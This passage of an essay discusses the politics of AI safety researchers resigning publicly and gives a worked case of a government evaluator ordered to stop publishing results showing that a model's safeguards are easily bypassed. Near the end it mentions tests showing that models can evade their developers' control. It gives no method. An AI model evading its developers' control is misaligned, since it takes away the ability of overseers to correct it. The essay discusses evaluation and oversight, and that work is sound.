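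Critics then turned to politics. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how the researcher Parker Thayer examined the accounts that shared the posts in their first minutes and linked them to funders including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom have invested in Anthropic. Thayer called the posts the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the episode a "psy op".

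These allegations concerned other people's money and politics, and weren't evidence that Coxon belonged to a party or had coordinated with anyone. People who already feared AI would have shared his posts quickly even if nobody had planned it. The reaction also crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, while the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and the Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress.

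Still, Thayer's story was easy to believe because Anthropic already had a political reputation. After the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, Fox News reported on the Democratic ties of Anthropic employees. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that federal records name anyone who gives a candidate or committee at least $200 in total. Mission Local counted 34 Anthropic employees who had given a combined $200,000 to Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 53. Someone who resigns from such a company can expect critics to search these records for her, her friends and her funders.

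No single fact about Coxon's finances shows what his motives were. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he couldn't profit from raising the company's value. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. His warning could have lowered their price, or raised it if it led to strict rules that kept out smaller competitors.

A researcher planning to resign publicly can deal with much of this beforehand. She can publish her donations, shareholdings and outside funding with her statement, and say both what she saw and what she did not see. She should brief politicians of both parties at the same time, so that neither appears to have recruited her. Including at least one claim that someone can check also helps. Coxon's warning was mostly a prediction, so his critics had little to examine other than Coxon himself.

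There is little evidence so far that Coxon's resignation changed a government decision. The White House Accord came three weeks later, but officials already had other reasons to act.

### A worked case: keep testing, stop publishing

Suppose an evaluator at a government testing centre finds that users can easily get around the safeguards of a leading American model. Her manager tells her to keep testing but stop publishing, as the White House told CAISI in June 2026. He gives no end date, and nobody has asked her to change a result.

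A safety researcher whose findings are kept from the public should first find out who receives her reports. If the developer gets them and repairs the flaws, she is still reducing the danger. Resigning would end that work, and her post might stay empty for months. Staying is much harder to defend if nobody with authority reads the reports. The public loses something in either case, because businesses will choose models without knowing what she found, and other scientists can't check her methods.

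She can brief legislators without leaving her job. Federal law lets employees give information to Congress, though she can't pass classified material or a company's trade secrets to people who aren't allowed to receive them. She should see an outside lawyer first. She may be able to tell a committee how many evaluations the centre has held back, when the order came and whether anyone explained it, without describing any flaws. The committee can then demand the reports. Senator Budd's request in 2026 didn't get CAISI publishing again, so she shouldn't expect a quick result. A committee whose leaders are willing to issue subpoenas would have a better chance.

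Leaving would let her criticise the order openly, but her confidentiality duties would still apply. She could tell the public that the government was withholding results, but not what the results were.

The choice depends on the facts, but in this case she should stay, ask for the order and its reasons in writing, and brief Congress if she has no satisfactory answer within, say, 60 days.

- The developer never receives the results. She should go to the inspector general at once, because users are exposed to a flaw that nobody is repairing.
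- A manager changes a finding. She should refuse to sign it and report the change, then leave if the altered version stands.
- Britain's institute is testing the same model and can publish. Her silence then costs the public less, which strengthens the case for staying.
- Nobody else can run the tests. This makes her work more valuable and also gives her leverage, so she should ask for a publication date before she considers resigning.
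- The order covers only instructions that would help an attacker. She should probably accept it, provided the centre still publishes whether the model passed.

### When a government wants the findings for itself

That evaluator has a problem because her government values the tests. Officials who take AI risk seriously may classify the results or use them against a foreign country or a company they dislike.

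Under the June 2026 order, developers see classified assessments of their models only if the NSA's director agrees. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones. It may want to exploit a flaw that a developer would want to repair, so an evaluator's safety research could end up being used as a weapon. Before joining such a programme, she should ask who must tell the developer about a dangerous flaw, and how soon. If nobody has that duty, that is a reason to decline.

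Selective testing is harder to spot. Outsiders could suspect it in CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models, or in the June order that singled out Anthropic. Two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the company's chief executive had given money to a group that spends on elections. None of this proves that officials acted for political reasons. But an evaluator whose tests could shut down a company's products must be able to show that she would have treated its competitors the same way. She can set the pass mark before testing, run the same test on every comparable model, and record who asked for the test.

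Researchers can also make cooperation with other countries harder by presenting their work as a way to beat China. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate campaigners long saw China as undermining their efforts, with some reason, and that it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. If a test shows that models can evade their developers' control, Chinese developers need to know about it too, but an American official may see sharing the result as giving away an advantage. A researcher who accepts the "security" label should get agreement at the start on which findings she may share abroad. These should include methods for detecting a loss of control, but not instructions for breaking into a computer network.
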